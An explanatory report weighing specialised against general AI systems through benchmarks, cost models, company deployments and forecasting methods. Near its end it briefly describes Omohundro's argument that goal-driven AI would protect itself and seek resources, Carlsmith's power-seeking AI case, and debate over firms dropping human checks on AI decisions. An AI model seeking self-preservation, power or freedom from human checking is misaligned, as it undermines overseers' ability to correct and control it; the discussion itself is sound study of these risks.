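The small networks did better on three of the tasks, but by tiny margins. The oedema collection has only 2,264 images, so a difference of 0.18 percentage points is at most about four images. For glaucoma, RETFound was ahead on two other measures. A fair reading is that RETFound and the small networks were about equal on three tasks and that RETFound had a small lead on the fourth. That task was the hardest because it requires distinguishing between similar stages of a disease, some of which are rare in the data.

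All of these networks ended up specialised, because each learned a single diagnostic task. The comparison is only about what they should learn first, and starting with everyday photographs was usually good enough. On average, networks without any earlier training were 5 to 18 percentage points less accurate than those that had it.

### Weather and proteins

Weather forecasting is the clearest case where a specialised system still performs best. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which only forecasts, is on average as good three days ahead as earlier models were at two, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. The meteorologist Michael Lowry wrote that, up to early September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead.

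Those comparisons with other weather models and human forecasters show that a specialised system can be excellent, but not how a general-purpose model would do with the same data. A general model also has little need to make its own hurricane forecast when it can look up DeepMind's and explain it.

People now design proteins with both general and specialised models. OpenAI used to have a specialised model for this, GPT-4b micro, which it trained on proteins and information about their evolution and function (*Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*). In November 2026, it announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

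The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes the main laboratory test, in which GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to one of five targets. Specialised models then worked out the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates to test. Of the 322 proteins a partner company made, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model from 2023, reported 19%, though for a partly different set of targets.

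GPT-6.2 also redesigned the parts of small antibodies that bind to their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound to it. This task is easier because the model starts with antibodies that already work and only has to preserve their binding.

General models did better than specialised ones in some tests run entirely on a computer. When designing a protein around a fragment with a fixed shape, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the specialised RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. When predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialised DiffDock-L 50%, according to *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage. The article adds that the general models may have memorised some of the test material, and that they are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure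 from its sequence. AlphaFold, the best-known specialised system in biology, was built for that task and still seems useful for it.

### What favours each design

Differences in training data explain a lot of these results. Most teaching material is public text, which general models have already been trained on. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger general model may therefore absorb most of what specialised training was meant to add. General models are trained on much less data linking DNA sequences to laboratory measurements, and reasoning can't easily make up for that, which probably explains why GPT-5.2 did so badly on the biology tasks. But the specialised biology model lost its advantage once a broader model had the same data, so its lead seems to have come from the data and not from being narrow. Specialised weather models might lose their lead in the same way if anyone finds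 it worthwhile to train a general model on weather records.

Jiang and colleagues also think that the benefits of specialisation have lasted longest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, programming and diagnosis. The olympiad results only partly support this. Checkable answers made it possible to train o1-ioi, but they were just as useful for training o3. Such feedback gives a specialised system a lead only until developers of general models use it too.

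How detailed the feedback is also matters. NVIDIA's procedure kept improving over five rounds at the olympiad, where each submission gets a score for every subtask. On problems from a university contest, where a program only passes or fails, Ultra-CC went from solving 9.0 of the 12 problems to 9.6 in two rounds and then stopped improving. Weather models benefit from detailed feedback too, since a nearly correct forecast still scores well.

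General models tend to do better on tasks that need long chains of reasoning. InnoSpark-235B scored about 85% on questions about the Chinese school curriculum, close to the best models, but it solved fewer than one in five problems from a difficult mathematics competition. It had the knowledge but couldn't sustain a long argument. Grading a photograph of a retina doesn't require long reasoning, and a network with 28 million weights can do it well. Some jobs also need knowledge of several fields at once. In Han and colleagues' test, models averaged 38.6% on questions within one science and 32.0% on questions that combined two or more. A model that knows only one of those sciences would presumably do even worse on the combined questions.

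How long specialised systems keep their lead varies widely. In programming and education, the lead lasted months. RFdiffusion is more than three years old, and a general model has only recently passed it, on a computer test. Weather models haven't lost their lead yet. These are only a few cases, and the dates partly reflect what the big developers chose to work on. OpenAI, for example, worked hard on programming before it announced anything comparable for proteins.

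A specialised system can also regain the lead, because its developers can start again from a newer, better general model. The NVIDIA team did this by training such a model for a single pass on fewer than half a million worked solutions. In programming, at least, the competition is now mostly between general models and modified copies of them.

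## Which design do costs and customers favour?

Most buyers want a system that is good enough for the job, and they choose among those by price, speed and convenience. A specialised system can therefore win customers without performing better than a general one. Developers pay once to make a system and then a little more each time someone uses it, and these two costs favour different designs.

### Making the system

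Suppose a base model costs G to train, adapting it costs a for each task, and training a separate model from scratch costs s for each task. For n tasks, the shared base model costs G + na in total, while separate models cost ns. The base model is therefore cheaper when

n > G/(s − a)

With invented figures of $1 billion for the base model, $1 million for each adaptation and $50 million for each separate model, G/(s − a) is about 20.4, so the base model becomes cheaper at the 21st task. (In Barnett's trillion-dollar example, it becomes cheaper at the second task.) If a separate model costs only $2 million, the base model is cheaper only for more than 1,000 tasks. Simple predictive systems, such as those that score loan applications, are closer to this case.

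The formula assumes that both routes lead to equally good systems. For jobs that depend on ordinary language and background knowledge, there may be no known way to train a good system on narrow data, which makes s effectively infinite. The formula also assumes that whoever wants the specialised systems pays G. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, its users don't pay G, so even a customer with a single task gains from using it if adapting it costs less than building a system from scratch.

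### Running the system

A large language model does billions of calculations for each word it writes, whether it is answering a question about constitutional law or sorting holiday reviews. A customer who only needs to sort reviews pays for a lot of unused ability. A small model fine-tuned on reviews needs far less computing.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a specialised version costs $200,000 to make and cuts the cost of each query from $0.0025 to $0.0005. That saves $0.002 per query, so the developer recovers the $200,000 after 100 million queries.

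| Queries | General model, unchanged | Small specialised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $2,500 | $200,500 |
| 100 million | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 billion | $2.5 million | $700,000 |
| 10 billion | $25 million | $5.2 million |

A service with 10,000 queries a day would take 27 years to reach the break-even point of 100 million queries, and one with 3,000 a minute would take 23 days. The task has to stay much the same for that long, because a new policy or product may require new examples and more training. If the general model's price halves, the saving shrinks to $0.00075 per query and the break-even point rises to about 267 million queries.

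Training costs favour a few shared base models, because training is a one-off expense that can be spread over many tasks. A large model's unused abilities add to the cost of every query, so running costs favour small specialised versions. A large company may therefore do best to adapt a small general model for its busiest and most stable tasks and send everything else to a large one.

### A test at Airbnb

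A comparison published by the rental company Airbnb is useful because Airbnb buys AI models rather than selling them. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha tested models that check whether content on the site breaks its rules on pricing and payments. Airbnb runs this check thousands of times a minute and needs each answer within 200 milliseconds. The engineers used hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's examples to fine-tune a small version of Gemma 4, a general model that Google publishes for download.

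Fine-tuning raised Gemma's F1 score from 0.563 to 0.902, about level with the best commercial models. F1 combines the share of flagged items that really break the rules with the share of violations the model catches, and a perfect score is 1. The fine-tuned model typically answered in 35 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and at Airbnb's volume it cost roughly a hundredth as much to run.

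The small model also gave the engineers more control. It returns a score, so they can set the score at which the site blocks an item. GPT-6.1 Sol returns only a verdict, so they could change its balance between missed violations and false alarms only by rewriting the prompt. With a short prompt, it caught 96% of violations, but 18% of the items it flagged were not violations.

These advantages depend on heavy traffic. A rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while companies that sell access to large models charge by the amount of text. Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, the large commercial models were cheaper. The comparison covers only running costs, not the cost of labelled examples or engineers' time. For tasks that change from week to week or have little traffic, Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a large general model with a good prompt.

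### Work that stays broad

There is little reason to specialise AI for some kinds of work, such as management. Barnett suggested that an AI chief executive would benefit from being extremely general, even more so than a human, whereas an AI translator could manage with much less computing. A manager's decisions are also few and varied, and a bad one can cost far more than the computing behind it. If an AI manager makes 200 decisions a day at $1 each, a specialised version that costs $200,000 and makes each decision for 10 cents would take about three years to pay for itself. A single poor decision about a factory could cost more than the specialised version saved.

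Even jobs that look narrow usually include some unusual cases. Most messages to a customer-service desk may be about refunds and cancellations, but occasionally someone is locked out of a flat at midnight with a sick child. A small model can handle the refunds, but it also has to recognise when a message is beyond it. That can take some of the broad understanding its developers left out to save money.

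### Designs in between

Developers can make a broad model cheaper to run by building it as a mixture of experts, the kind of model that Jin and colleagues modified to remove hazardous knowledge. In an ordinary network, every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts network, many of the layers contain several smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra uses only a tenth of its weights for each token, so it needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary network of its size, though it still needs enough memory for all the weights.

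The word "expert" is misleading, because developers don't usually assign one expert to law and another to chemistry. Developers train the experts and the router together, and the resulting division of work doesn't have to match any recognisable subject. A developer therefore can't normally remove one expert and sell it as a legal model. Customers get one general model that is cheaper to run, which weakens the case for specialising.

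Companies also use the word "router" for software that chooses among whole models. Forlini reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's Dots began sending some tasks to models that need less computing than GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's top model. By OpenAI's own measurements, the newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. If 80% of tasks went to a model at that price and the rest to the top model, the average cost would fall by about 69%. The saving would be smaller if the router sent the cheaper model some tasks that the top model then had to redo. The cheaper models are still general-purpose, so this kind of routing divides work by difficulty rather than by subject.

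Other routers try to send each kind of task to the model that is best at it. *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper* (Edwards, 2025) describes one from the startup Not Diamond, which found that 85% of companies using AI use more than one model. Not Diamond has a commercial interest in a high figure, since only those companies need a router. IBM, whose venture chief praises the idea in the article, is an investor in Not Diamond.

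A third option is a team of agents, each with its own role, instructions and tools. The open-source program MetaGPT imitates a software company, with agents acting as product manager, architect, engineer and tester. One general model can play every role, as in Google's operating-system demonstration. Developers can also use a different model for each role, and some researchers think most of those models should be small.

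### The case for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), from a group at NVIDIA, defines a small model as one that runs at a useful speed on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Its main argument is that agents use only a small part of a general model's abilities. Much of their work is short, repetitive steps, such as interpreting a command or preparing input for another program. Developers write long prompts to keep a large model to these steps, when they could fine-tune a small one to do the same. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. A small model trained on a single output format is also less likely to produce output the next program can't read.

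The paper explains how developers could switch gradually from a large model to small ones. They would start with a large model and record the agent's requests to it. After removing personal information, they would sort the records into recurring kinds of task and fine-tune a small model for each. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. The paper also estimates how many of the calls to large models in three open-source agents could go to small ones.

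| Agent | What it does | Calls that small models could handle |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates office workflows | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates programs through the screen | 70% |

The group based these figures on its judgement of how the agents work and didn't test them by replacing the models. If all calls currently cost the same and small models cost a twentieth as much, using small models for 60% of calls would cut the bill by 57%. The real saving might be lower because the remaining calls are the difficult ones, such as designing a system or working out why a program failed, which probably need more computing than average.

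One objection is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. The paper argues that fine-tuning can close the gap, and that agent systems break complicated work into steps too simple for the extra understanding to matter. That is plausible for many steps, and Airbnb's results support it for one. But breaking the work down takes broad understanding, and in the paper's own examples planning is one of the jobs that still need a large model.

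The group is less sure about economies of scale. A general model that serves thousands of customers can keep its chips busy, while a specialised model's chips may sit idle for much of the day. The group calls this objection valid and the question unsettled. Airbnb's break-even point suggests that idle chips are a serious problem for a company with little traffic.

*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a 2025 survey, likewise recommends small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgements and work with very long documents. NVIDIA has interests on both sides, since it makes some of the small models its researchers cite as evidence and also sells the chips that run the large ones.

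### American firms and Chinese models

Some of the best information about what companies do comes from an investigation of American firms that use Chinese models with downloadable weights, published in November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The Republican chairmen have a reason to emphasise how common the practice is, because they consider it dangerous and want government money for American alternatives. But the committees had documents and briefings from three companies, and concluded that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

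Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. These are the frequent, stable tasks for which the cost model favours specialised versions. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model.

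The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. It told the committees that it could replace most of them almost immediately, although one, embedded in a larger system, might take six months. Because the $5,000 threshold is low, the count is better evidence of how easy these models are to try than of how much work they do.

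Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so in the cost model's terms they got the base model without paying G. Later companies may have to pay. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

It is hard to tell how typical these three companies are. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because a company can run a model for years after downloading it once, and a hobbyist can download ten without using any. Spending figures leave out most of this use because the models are free.

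Other evidence suggests that general tools are replacing specialised ones. Kerry and Mishra cite a McKinsey survey in which the gap between companies' use of AI of any kind and their use of generative AI, such as chatbots, shrank from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 7 in 2024. They think generative tools are taking over work that once needed separate systems, such as fraud detection. That may be happening, but the survey is weak evidence for it. A bank that gives its marketing department a chatbot also narrows the gap, even if it keeps its old fraud detector. Kerry and Mishra add that most medical-imaging and self-driving systems still use specialised models. (Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from Meta, Google and Amazon.)

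### General agents for consumers

Many consumers have chosen very broad products. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in August 2026, and by late October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That is fast growth, but the figure doesn't measure regular use. Meta also has an unusual advantage in finding customers, since 3.64 billion people use its apps every day.

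Meta has a financial reason to make its agent, Muse, general. Muse is free, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). He expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). An agent that can arrange any kind of purchase gives Meta a cut of more transactions than one that only books hotels.

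Running costs are the main weakness of these products. SpaceX's Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users by November 2026, but Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026) reports that Elon Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue. OpenAI at first offered Dots only to customers who paid at least $100 a month. In December it added them to the $20 plan, which it said more efficient models had made possible. But the lower price doesn't prove that Dots cover their costs, and Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expected to burn through $45 billion in cash in 2026.

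People may want general agents because most of their errands are rare. Someone who disputes an internet bill once a year has little reason to find and learn a separate program for it. But if millions of people use the same agent, the company that runs it handles those disputes often. It can then train a cheap specialised model to handle them, and its customers needn't know about it.

Edwards heard a similar question about whether people will book a hotel room with a bathtub and a west-facing view through ChatGPT or through a specialised agent with a detailed hotel database. People could easily use both, by asking a general agent that passes the request to a specialised hotel service. The general agent would resemble the coordinating service Drexler described in 2019, except that it could also do much of the work itself.

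## How do people predict the design of future AI?

Prices and customers largely explain which AI systems sell in 2026. A forecast for 2035 also has to allow for designs nobody sells yet, including some nobody has thought of. Forecasters have tried extending current systems, comparing AI with brains or older technologies, asking what developers have reason to build, reasoning about all possible designs, and polling experts.

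Most predictions about AI design are conditional or have no date, rather than taking the form "X will happen by year Y", which makes it hard to say when one has failed. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) counts any claim that narrows our expectations as a prediction, including conditional ones. One of its examples is that human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if it is cheap to run and easy to copy.

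### Extending current systems

The simplest method is to assume that future AI will work like present AI, only better. In 2016 the safety researcher Paul Christiano used the phrase "prosaic AGI" for a system that matches human behaviour without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He gave it only a "reasonable chance", meaning more than 10%, but he wanted researchers to concentrate on it because it was the one kind of advanced AI they could already study.

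Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the details. Suppose the most likely version of some detail has a 25% chance of being right. Researchers who assume that version will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the answer in advance could make their work at most four times as productive.

Predictions that extend a trend depend on which trend the forecaster chooses. In 2021 Ngo pointed out that AI systems had mastered chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding while being much less general than people had expected. He thought this pattern would continue until after AI was superhuman at programming and proving theorems. Someone looking at GPT-2 and GPT-3 that year could have chosen a different trend, in which each new model does more kinds of task than the last. Both trends were real, but the first suggests that a fairly specialised system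 will solve the next hard problem, while the second suggests that a more general one will.

Extrapolation can also fail because the methods change. An article on the news site Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, quotes LeCun and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, two prominent researchers who expect such a change. Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" and said the field was now back in an age of research.

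A new method wouldn't necessarily break the trend in AI capability. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that past breakthroughs let progress continue when older methods stopped benefiting from more computing power. He expects the next breakthrough to start where language models leave off and progress to continue at the same rate. This is a reasonable way to forecast how capable AI will be, but it is less useful for predicting design, because a new method could keep capability on trend and still change whether one system or many do the work.

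### Brains and evolution

The human brain is the only known system that can do everything people do, so many forecasters use it as a guide. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the brain to estimate when AI would match people. Alexander explains her method, known as biological anchors, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also on Astral Codex Ten.

Cotra made several guesses about how much computing it would take to train such an AI. Some started from the computing power of one human brain. Another was the total computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations. GPT-3, the leading model at the time, had needed about 10^23. She took a weighted average of her guesses, then calculated when bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make the training affordable. Her central estimate was the early 2050s.

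Most of Cotra's model held up, but it badly underestimated progress in algorithms. Cotra assumed, mainly because of one paper on image recognition, that better algorithms would make computing about 1.3 times as effective each year. The true figure was about 3. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. This underestimate and some smaller errors meant that the model predicted 3.6-fold annual growth in effective computing power, when the actual growth was 10.7-fold. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years to close at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

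Biological anchors mainly forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, and it largely assumes the design. Cotra considered a system with roughly a person's range of abilities, trained by something like today's methods. If a collection of specialised services could do the same work with far less computing, her estimate of the computing needed would be too high.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, also starts from the brain but expects a completely different kind of AI. He argues that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. The design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with these brains invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that language models lack a fairly simple way of learning that nobody has discovered yet. He guesses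 that AI that learns this way will arrive in 5 to 25 years, and that one gaming computer's graphics chip might be enough to train it.

Byrnes thinks the resulting AI would be extremely general. People can learn industrial design without being bred for it, and he thinks copies of a single AI design could likewise learn new jobs without any developer, human or AI, adapting them first.

The brain proves that such a learner is possible, but not that anyone will find it before improved language models can do the same jobs, or that it would be the cheapest way to do them. Alexander's cars and cranes are a reason to doubt that it would be the cheapest. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, which people could have added much earlier.

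### Which past cases count?

A forecaster who uses a reference class picks a set of past cases, sees how they turned out and expects the new case to turn out similarly. This kind of comparison was part of the argument over Drexler's AI services. Ngo used the evolution of intelligence as his reference class. Evolution has produced general intelligence once, in a species of individuals who pursue open-ended goals, so he thought general AI would probably also consist of individuals with such goals. He thought this especially likely if AI came from a fairly random search with a lot of computing power, as human intelligence had.

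Shah thought the history of technology was better evidence. Drexler's model fits that history well, because people have usually automated work by building a specific tool for each job. Another critic accepted Ngo's comparison with a search but pointed out that the result depends on what the search rewards. Evolution rewarded reproduction, which seems to favour agents, whereas AI researchers keep the programs that make money or impress their colleagues, and those might well be services.

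Ngo replied that no past technology had resembled either a unified general agent or a collection of services able to do every human task. Shah called this "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's example with one of its own, though he agreed that evolution deserved some weight.

Forecasters who agree on every fact about AI can still make very different predictions if they give different weights to evolution and the history of technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evolution suggests a 90% chance that the most capable AI will be a unified agent, and that the history of technology suggests 20%. Weighting them equally gives 55%. Giving evolution four-fifths of the weight raises the answer to 76%, and giving it one-fifth lowers it to 34%.

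A better approach is to ask what caused the outcome in each class and whether AI shares that cause. Evolution couldn't copy a skill from one brain to another, so each animal had to carry or learn everything it needed. Developers can copy a trained network in minutes, which is a reason to compare AI with technology instead. But nobody designs the inner workings of a neural network by hand, as engineers do with a crane, so in that respect AI is closer to evolution.

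Armstrong and Sotala propose another test for patterns drawn from history, which is to ask whether the pattern would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does well because it seems to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's prediction of another technological revolution, based on the timing of earlier ones, does worse because the industrial revolution might have come much later if Europe had had little coal.

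### What developers have reason to build

People can also predict the design of future AI from developers' incentives. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would benefit them. He argues that by 2070 people will probably be able to build such systems and have strong incentives to do so.

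Carlsmith gives three reasons. Such systems would be useful, since many valuable jobs require planning over a long period. The available training techniques might also make them the easiest systems to build, even for jobs that don't need all these properties. And planning or strategic understanding might emerge as a by-product of making a system more sophisticated. The last two reasons don't require any customer to want a planner, so they could still hold if Drexler was right about what customers need. (Whether such systems would then seek power is a separate step in the 2022 version's six-premise argument.)

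The weakness of predicting from incentives is that they usually conflict, and the forecast depends on which is strongest. Drexler also argued from incentives when he said that customers would be satisfied with services. Ngo and Shah disagreed about the pressure to stop checking an AI's decisions. Shah thought people could check important decisions at little cost, much as a driver follows a map application but still notices a closed road. Ngo thought such a person would do little more than stand ready to stop the AI. Most companies can afford checking that adds 1% to the cost of a decision, but if it doubles the cost, their competitors have a strong reason to stop checking.

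### The space of possible designs

Some writers try to avoid predicting what developers will do by asking what nearly all advanced AI designs would have in common. In the best-known example, AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any advanced AI with goals would try to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers prevented it. If that were true, it wouldn't matter much which design developers chose.

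In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judge Omohundro's claims to be much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must. A forecaster can infer what we will probably build from what most possible designs are like only if developers choose more or less at random, but developers keep designs that sell and discard designs that cause trouble in testing. We can therefore learn as little about real designs by counting possible ones as we could about real problems by counting sets of functions.

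The method works better for ruling things out, because a proof that no design can do something also applies to designs nobody has invented yet. But such proofs may exclude less than they seem to. For example, Armstrong and Sotala conclude that the No Free Lunch results put almost no limits on future AI.

### Surveys and markets

Forecasters can also survey many experts and let each choose their own method of prediction. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for a report in 2025, about three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This prediction about design is limited, because researchers who agree that current methods won't be enough may disagree completely about what will replace them. The survey question also didn't cover whether current methods might take over most of the world's AI work without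 ever producing AGI.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a probability of about 70%. Traders lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be careful. But a market needs a question that somebody can settle on a fixed date, and most questions about design are vague. Two researchers did write a precise one when they bet on whether transformers would still lead in language tasks at the start of 2027. Long-range questions are also a problem, because a trader has to tie up money for years to profit from being right about 2035.

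### A forecast for 2035

A forecaster can combine these methods by breaking a question into parts. Take the question whether a few general models will do most AI work in 2035. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there is a 70% chance that today's methods persist, and that if they do, the chance of "yes" is 85%. If they don't persist, suppose the chance is 50%. Then:

P(yes) = 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.745, or 74.5%

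The next table shows what happens to that answer when one input moves by 15 percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Input | Answer if 15 points lower | Answer if 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that today's methods persist (70%) | 69.3% | 79.8% |
| Chance of "yes" if they persist (85%) | 64.0% | 85.0% |
| Chance of "yes" if they don't (50%) | 70.0% | 79.0% |

The second input matters most because it applies in 70% of cases. The first gets more attention because people like to argue about whether language models are a dead end, but it can't change the answer much. With the other inputs fixed, someone certain that today's methods will disappear gets 50%, and someone certain that they will last gets 85%.

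The third input is also close to a guess, and varying it from 20% to 80% moves the answer from 65.5% to 83.5%. Cotra's model had a similar weakness. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised it for using single values for important quantities, which made the model too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates many forecasters now expect.

The wording of the question can affect the forecast more than anything discussed above. For example, Cursor's programming model is an adapted copy of a general model, so a forecaster has to decide whether its work counts as a general model's. If adapted copies count as specialised, the 85% might fall to 40%, and the final answer would drop to 43%. Two people who expect the same systems could therefore disagree about whether "yes" is likely.

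The 70% comes roughly from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. Alexander applies it to AI methods. In its usual form, if a method has led for *a* years, the probability that it will lead for another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so under this rule it has a 50% chance of still leading in 2035. Alexander dates modern deep learning from 2010, so its chance of still leading in 2035 is 16/(16 + 9), or 64%.

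These figures measure how long a comparable breakthrough takes to appear. A new method also needs time to take over most of the work, which is a reason to go somewhat higher than 64%. But the estimate also depends on the starting date, and choosing that date is another choice of reference class. If the reasoning models of 2024 count as a new method, that method is only two years old and its chance of lasting until 2035 is 18%. Those models were just as general as the ones they replaced, though, so a change of that size wouldn't much affect whether future AI is specialised or general.

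### Designs nobody has invented

The 30% in this forecast is the probability of "something else". A forecaster can estimate it from how often methods have changed, but past changes are much less useful for predicting what the something else will be like. The forecast gives it a 50% chance of being general because the forecaster doesn't know, not because half of all new designs are thought to be general.

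People who predict future designs in more detail usually add an assumption. Byrnes can describe his AI in detail because he assumes that it will learn as the brain does. Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues expect more specialised systems with separate modules. A forecaster might split the 30% equally between a brain-like design, a specialised modular design and something entirely unknown, and give "yes" a 90%, 20% and 50% chance respectively. The total would rise only from 74.5% to 75.5%, because the first two nearly cancel out. It would change much more if the forecaster had a good reason to favour one of them.

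Any new design would probably have to do something better or more cheaply than existing systems, or companies wouldn't switch to it. If training it were expensive, companies would have a reason to use one trained model for many tasks. If Byrnes is right that training would cost almost nothing, they wouldn't have that reason, and the design would be general only because it could learn any job by itself.

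The safety of an unknown design is harder to predict, because whether it would form long-term goals or people could read its plans depends on details that don't exist yet. Christiano thought safety research on prosaic AI would still be useful if the forecast was wrong, because a new kind of AI would probably share many techniques with the old one. But Byrnes thinks most safety research on language models doesn't apply to the AI he expects.

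### When expert judgement deserves trust

All these methods depend on judgement somewhere, if only in choosing the numbers. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to see how good that judgement has been. Experts often disagreed by fifty years or more. The most quoted result was that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that it came from a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to identify experts recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so some people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

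Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. People working specifically on AGI placed it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that either group knows more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it and, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out, to publish a prediction.

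The more useful part of Armstrong and Sotala's paper draws on psychologists' research into when experts do well. Experts tend to be good at repeated tasks in stable conditions, especially when they quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasting the design of AI in 2035 is nearly the opposite, a one-off task in a fast-changing field where feedback takes years. Experts can improve their chances by dividing the problem into parts and making short-term predictions along the way. Writing the reasoning down as a model also helps, because simple models often do better than the experts whose rules they follow. A model is also easier to correct. For example, when John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model, it gave a date of 2030.

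Short-term predictions about AI can be quite good. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, scores 421 people's forecasts of how far AI would progress by the end of that year. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
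| Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer for simple tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did best on some of the benchmarks, where they had past scores to extend, and their revenue forecasts were off by almost half. None of the questions was about the design of AI systems. Those who expected AI to outdo people by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year is weak evidence of whose view of the next decade is right.

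Longer-term forecasts can change a lot within months. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracked the predictions of three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. During 2025 all three pushed back their dates for an AI that could outdo the best programmers at a leading AI company, and then early in 2026 two of them returned to earlier dates. Revising forecasts in response to evidence is sensible, but swings like these suggest that each date should have had wide error bars.

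Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that takes hard work and money, which they call grind, from progress that takes a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long a large engineering project will take, but nobody is good at predicting when an insight will come. They note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproven since 1859, will be solved. Grind may also lead to insight, because work on better AI systems may produce tools that help researchers find the next design. Byrnes expects language models to help in that way, but he thinks people will make the discovery.

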